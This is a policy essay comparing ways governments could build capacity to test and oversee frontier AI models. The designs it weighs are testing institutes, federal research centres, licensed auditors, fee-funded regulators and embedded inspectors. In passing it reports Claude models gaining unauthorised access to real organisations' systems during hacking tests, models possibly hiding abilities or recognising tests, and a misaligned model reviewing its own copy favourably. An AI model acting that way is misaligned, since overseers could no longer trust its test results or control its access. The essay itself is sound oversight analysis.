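When the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, it could require more, whereas the British institute would have had to ask again. Before August, the EU also depended on companies' cooperation. Its cybersecurity agency was relying on an offer from Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Commission can now demand access to a model.

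A legal power also applies to every company, including those that would never volunteer, and it can give regulators information from people the company does not control. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. A similar channel might have helped the Boeing employees who knew about problems with the 737 MAX but did not tell the FAA.

But officials can compel companies to provide only the information they know to ask for. A company can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the fact that matters, as the FAA found with Boeing's MCAS software. An official who has never built a secure test environment may not notice that a reply omits how the model reached the internet. Access to the weights is also of little use to an office without the people and computers to run experiments on them.

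China's reviewers have had far more practice than the AI Office, with hundreds of services to judge. They have probably become good at predicting which answers will embarrass the government, but they don't learn from this work whether a model can break into a computer network. A company that knows what the reviewers look for also has little reason to prepare for anything else.

The British institute has no legal powers, but it has repeatedly found flaws that companies acknowledged and tried to fix. The AI Office has legal powers but has not yet shown publicly that it can find such flaws. If the Commission opens its investigations, it will have to explain to OpenAI and Anthropic exactly what they did wrong, and the companies' engineers will look for mistakes in the explanation.

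## Which ways of building capacity fit frontier AI

The British government has testers who can find flaws in a frontier model but cannot make a company fix them. The European Commission can order a company to fix a flaw but has few people able to find one. A government that wants access, skill, independence and authority together could try at least five designs:

- a government testing institute, like Britain's;
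- assessment by FFRDCs, the research centers that work almost wholly for the US government, or by national laboratories, most of which are FFRDCs themselves;
- independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that the government licenses;
- a regulator that charges the industry fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does;
- inspectors whom the company pays and the state supervises, like those who examined Huawei's equipment.

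To compare these ways of building capacity, suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and its own tests suggest that the model can break into a company's network without human help. Officials need to know whether it can, and whether the safeguards would stop a criminal from using that ability. If the safeguards would not, someone must be able to delay the release.

| Design | Access | Skill | Independence | Authority |
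|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | By agreement, unless a law requires it | High where pay rules are flexible | Good, but weaker if companies can stop cooperating | None, unless another body enforces its findings |
| FFRDCs or national laboratories | Through the agency that sponsors them | High in hacking and weapons, lower in training frontier models | Good towards companies, weaker towards the sponsor | The sponsor or another agency decides |
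| Licensed private auditors | By contract, which a law can require | Potentially high, since they can pay well | Poor if the company chooses and pays them | Usually only advice |
| Fee-funded regulator | By law | Depends on pay, but the budget is larger | Good towards any one company, weaker towards the industry | Can refuse or delay a release |
| Company-funded inspectors under state supervision | Potentially the deepest | High | Depends on how closely the state supervises them | The state decides |

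### A testing institute before the rules

Britain's institute has shown that government testers can find flaws that developers missed. NIST's experience with cryptography also supports this design, because a team of about a dozen cryptographers did much to restore the agency's independent judgement. The main danger is political. The Bureau of Standards lost its computing experts after disputes unrelated to computing, and the White House removed the new head of CAISI, the American testing centre, after four days.

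AI adds a problem of speed, because testers may get a new model every few months and can't start hiring when it arrives.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a pending American bill, would make CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, harder to push aside. According to Transformer, the bill would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, twice what it will have when a temporary loan runs out. Some members of Congress wanted more, but a House rule stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A few lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with the centre's work on safety. The Energy Department seems the most natural candidate, since its laboratories already know how to judge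 technology they buy.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build such capacity before they decide what rules to impose. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it.
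3. A dual-use technology that powerful will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start hiring experts, testing models and collecting information. Early rules can fail to cover the models they are meant for. A Californian bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Collecting information can require little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

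The American ban on Mythos and Fable came two months after their essay and supports their warning that an unprepared government may act clumsily. They expect critics to say that a stronger agency will look for excuses to use its powers, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. But officials acted largely without the agency's advice when they imposed the ban, which suggests that keeping an agency weak offers no protection either.

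Their claim that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount is less convincing. They reason that a 5% chance of helping with such an important change would justify the cost. But the same reasoning would justify almost any project with a small chance of success, and good testers are scarcer than money. Experts also need demanding work to stay skilled, so an institute that spent years waiting for rules might lose them. The model tests that Winter and Bullock recommend would at least give them work in the meantime.

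In the 30-day example, an institute that already had a test network and an agreement could start on the first day. It might spend ten days measuring what the model can do without safeguards, ten attacking the safeguards and ten checking the developer's fixes. That schedule is tight but possible, given that British testers have broken safeguards in hours. But the developer could send its fixes on the last day and release the model anyway, much as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the British institute could confirm that the final safeguards worked.

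### Research centers as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, proposes using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to fix a weakness in the White House's June order. Under that order, the director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold for hacking ability and also decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation wants the Defense Department to name qualified FFRDCs as outside assessors. Its candidates include centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

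This division of labour comes from FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, since the order contains none. The Federation admits that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

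FFRDCs cannot normally work for commercial clients, so they would have no financial stake in a developer's success, but they do depend on their sponsors. The NSA sponsors one of the Federation's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The center has plenty of relevant skill, but its sponsorship would make it a poor choice for checking the NSA's judgement.

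The Aerospace Corporation is the best precedent, because it judged other companies' missiles and satellites for decades without making any. But the Air Force wrote Aerospace's access into those companies' contracts. AI developers earn most of their money from other customers, so the government has less to bargain with, and a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI would need either a new law or the developers' consent to get the same access. Its engineers would also get less feedback than Aerospace's, who could see whether a rocket flew. They might never learn that a model they had passed later helped someone attack a hospital.

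FFRDCs have an advantage in running dangerous tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Centers that already handle classified work should be better at isolating a computer, though their staff can make mistakes too.

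To be useful in the 30-day example, an FFRDC would need a contract that let it start immediately. If it then took 20 days to test the model, the agencies would have ten days to read the results, decide whether the model crossed the threshold and warn the companies most at risk. They still could not stop the release under the June order, but they would have better evidence for using another power, such as export law, than they had when they banned Mythos and Fable.

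### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors can pay staff more than a government can and hire more quickly. The draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, though the developers would not have to follow their recommendations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited every six months. Transformer reports that CAISI would leave NIST, stay within the Commerce Department, and license and oversee the auditors. The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

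Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats turned against it within hours because of its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported the same day (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

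Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One part is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The act would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

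Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks truly independent verification and a requirement for records made at the time of each decision. Such records matter because an auditor investigating an accident in a test can't tell from a later explanation what the company knew when it decided to run the test.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some tougher provisions and some softer ones. He doubts that it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also lists a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. A company may know best which rules would work, but a legislature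 without its own experts would struggle to tell which clauses mainly serve the company.

The 737 MAX shows how delegated checks fail when the regulator lacks the staff or information to choose which work to review itself. Private auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but a developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one, which gives auditors who want more business a reason to be lenient. The government could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund, but it would still need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Winter and Bullock, who favour licensed auditors in principle, point out that the leading proposals for private oversight all depend on a capable government office to supervise it.

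An audit every six months would probably miss the release in the 30-day example, because if audit dates were independent of release dates, the chance of one falling within any particular 30 days would be about one in six. The law would also have to require a review of each major new model, preferably starting during training. Even then, under the Great American AI Act as drafted, the developer could read the auditor's objections and still release the model on schedule.

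### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already carried out something close to these audits. Early in 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside AI companies would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models.

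In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report, which included examples missing from the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

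The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

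There are good grounds for that doubt. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find weak arguments in it, but is unlikely to find facts that the company left out or never noticed. The tests themselves may also mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may recognise when they are being tested more often than it thinks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the tests. Any reassurance that depends on a model's limited abilities will no longer hold when a more capable model arrives.

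METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different risk, that Anthropic's models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR then got much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get employee-like access. The company had promised this in September and had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own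 risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to redact some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models.

Deeper access changed at least one judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

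The public, however, could check less of the reasoning than in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove secrets that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate aim, but much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's.

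Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Evaluators often won't be able to publish everything, for the reasons Anthropic gives. A government office with the legal right to read the unredacted evidence could do some of this checking instead, which is one of the best arguments for licensing auditors.

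Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. These ties are a problem in a field this small, although METR's published criticisms suggest that they have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, and only a law could change that.

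### A regulator paid by industry fees

Industry fees can give a regulator a large and steady budget. The FDA has the longest relevant record. Before 1992, drug companies complained that the agency had too few reviewers and took too long. A law passed that year let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs in return for a promise to decide most cases by a deadline. The deadline is now usually six months for urgent drugs and ten for others. Companies owe more than $4 million for a full application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

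Reviews did become faster. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

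The deadlines may have done some harm, though. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but Carpenter's group found a similar pattern in work published in 2012. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and Congress has to renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry that pays the fees, so companies can influence how the agency works even when they cannot influence a particular decision.

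This dependence would be worse for an AI regulator. Hundreds of companies pay drug fees, but five frontier developers might provide nearly all of an AI regulator's income, so losing one could cut its budget by a fifth. The developers could easily afford the fees. Each would pay $20 million a year toward a $100 million annual budget, and Anthropic expects to spend ten times as much on building evaluation capacity with the consultancy Accenture. To reduce the companies' influence, the legislature could set the fees and the regulator's goals itself, base the fees on revenue or computing power, and guarantee the budget if a company leaves the market.

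Drug reviewers also have the advantage that companies bring them trials in a form the agency helped design. Nobody has agreed on what an equivalent trial of a frontier model would look like. Even a well-funded regulator that lacked a reliable test might approve models without knowing whether they were safe.

A fee-funded regulator with authority over releases could hold back the model in the 30-day example. But Carpenter's findings suggest that if its legal deadline was also 30 days, it might rush an approval at the end. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal law, a developer could release its model without penalty if the regulator missed the deadline, so it could benefit from delivering its documents late. The clock should start only when the regulator has a working model and complete records, and should stop while it waits for repairs.

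### Inspectors inside the company

Britain's Huawei inspectors were paid by the company but supervised by GCHQ, and their findings were harsh. They still depended on Huawei for the source code, which was incomplete for years.

Inspectors who work inside an AI company are well suited to the speed of AI development because they could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a month before release. An outsider who finds a dangerous hacking ability on day five of a 30-day review has little time to understand it, but an inspector who watched it develop may already know which data and rewards produced it.

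Anthropic is building such a system without the state. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, about 27 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

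Accenture can afford specialists, but it also makes money by helping businesses use AI. It would lose some of that work if its evaluators regularly found the models unsafe. Ramo-Wooldridge had a similar conflict of interest, which the Air Force solved by moving most of the experts to a non-profit.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Those examiners answer to the government and can use its legal powers, which METR and Accenture cannot. Even so, examiners can grow too close to the banks they oversee. David Beim, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, found its examiners too deferential.

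In the 30-day example, state-supervised inspectors could tell the government at the start what the model had done in earlier tests and which safeguards the developer was still working on. They could also confirm that the finished model was the one they had studied. A government institute could then spend its month on the abilities that most worried the inspectors, and a separate body with legal authority could decide whether to delay the release. A combination like this seems more promising than any of the five designs alone. Fees could pay for all of it, and an FFRDC could run the riskiest tests. It would work only if the government had enough experts of its own to notice when the inspectors were wrong.

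### Pay, short terms and the revolving door

All five designs draw on the same small pool of experts. Winter and Bullock write that private pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. A government cannot match the highest offers, but it could come much closer for a small share of its budget. A hundred testers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, half of what the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI.

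Special pay has precedents in the United States. The main banking regulators set their own salaries outside the usual civil service scale, and since 2016 the FDA has been able to pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. Britain's institute already has a similar exemption. Colleagues who earn far less may resent these schemes, but a testing team is small enough for a ministry to tolerate that.

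Secondments are cheaper, because a university or company can lend an expert for a year or two. The American law on such loans, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities and some non-profits but not ordinary companies. Winter and Bullock want to open it to AI companies and suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Both ideas would bring in recent knowledge. But in a dispute like the one over Fable, many of the available experts would work for Anthropic or its competitors, so the reserve would need plenty of academics and retired engineers.

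Short appointments can work well for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually keeps its programme managers for only three to five years, so their knowledge stays fresh. Oversight depends more on accumulated experience, because a tester who has seen several generations of a company's models is more likely to notice what has changed. The task force that reviewed the Air Force's failed satellite programmes wanted managers to stay at least four years. An AI institute could hire specialists for short terms and keep a permanent core of staff to plan the tests and deal with the companies.

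Evidence from other fields suggests that movement between government and industry can bring both skill and bias. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had generally been tougher in their cases if they later joined private law firms. This may be because winning showed future employers how good they were. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

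One plausible explanation is that a lawyer's results are public, while few people will ever check whether an examiner should have rejected a patent. If so, AI testers who publish their findings have a reason to be demanding, since finding a serious flaw will impress future employers. Testers who report privately could do a company a favour without anyone noticing. The halt to CAISI's publications therefore makes movement between the centre and the companies riskier.

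Cooling-off rules limit the remaining danger. US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their job. A similar rule for AI would remove the most obvious temptation, and within a year much of what a tester knows about a company's unreleased models would be out of date. The rule would also put off recruits, because a year away from the leading companies can damage a career. To limit this, the government could pay testers during the ban and apply it only to companies whose models they had personally judged. People arriving from industry need a rule that keeps them away from their former employer's models for a time and makes them sell any shares in the company. That would have dealt with most of the conflict of interest in Collin Burns's case without CAISI losing its director.

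### Can AI tools make up for small staffs?

AI tools can read far more than any inspector. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training for signs of internet access. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed more than 400 working years to read those at five minutes each. A regulator with 40 technical staff could not attempt this without AI. Winter and Bullock suspect that private auditors will find it easier than government agencies to adopt such tools.

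Claude's review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This does not rule out missed incidents, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic's first search, in July, had covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. That search missed a batch containing one of the four incidents. Preparing records for outside scrutiny by METR led staff to discover the gap in August.

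Companies can also overlook faults in automated safeguards for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological dangers. An overseer that relied on the same kind of tool could have the same gap.

The best available oversight tools come from the companies that need overseeing. Anthropic already included a review by Claude in its own risk report. Even if a company doesn't sabotage its tools, a model may share the blind spots of the people and data that produced it, and a misaligned model may have reasons to review another copy of itself favorably. A dispute with the company could also cut off the overseer's tools when they are most needed, as parts of the NSA discovered when they lost Mythos 5.

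A government can reduce this dependence by checking each company's models with a competitor's, although models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes. It can also run open-weight models on its own computers. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, but no company can change or withdraw the government's copies.

An overseer should measure how much each of its tools misses. It could hide 100 invented incidents among the real records and count how many the tool finds. Someone would have to invent incidents realistic enough for a fair test, then judge the real cases the tool flagged. In the 30-day example, AI might reduce a month of reading to a day, leaving the government's experts more time to decide whether the model was safe to release.
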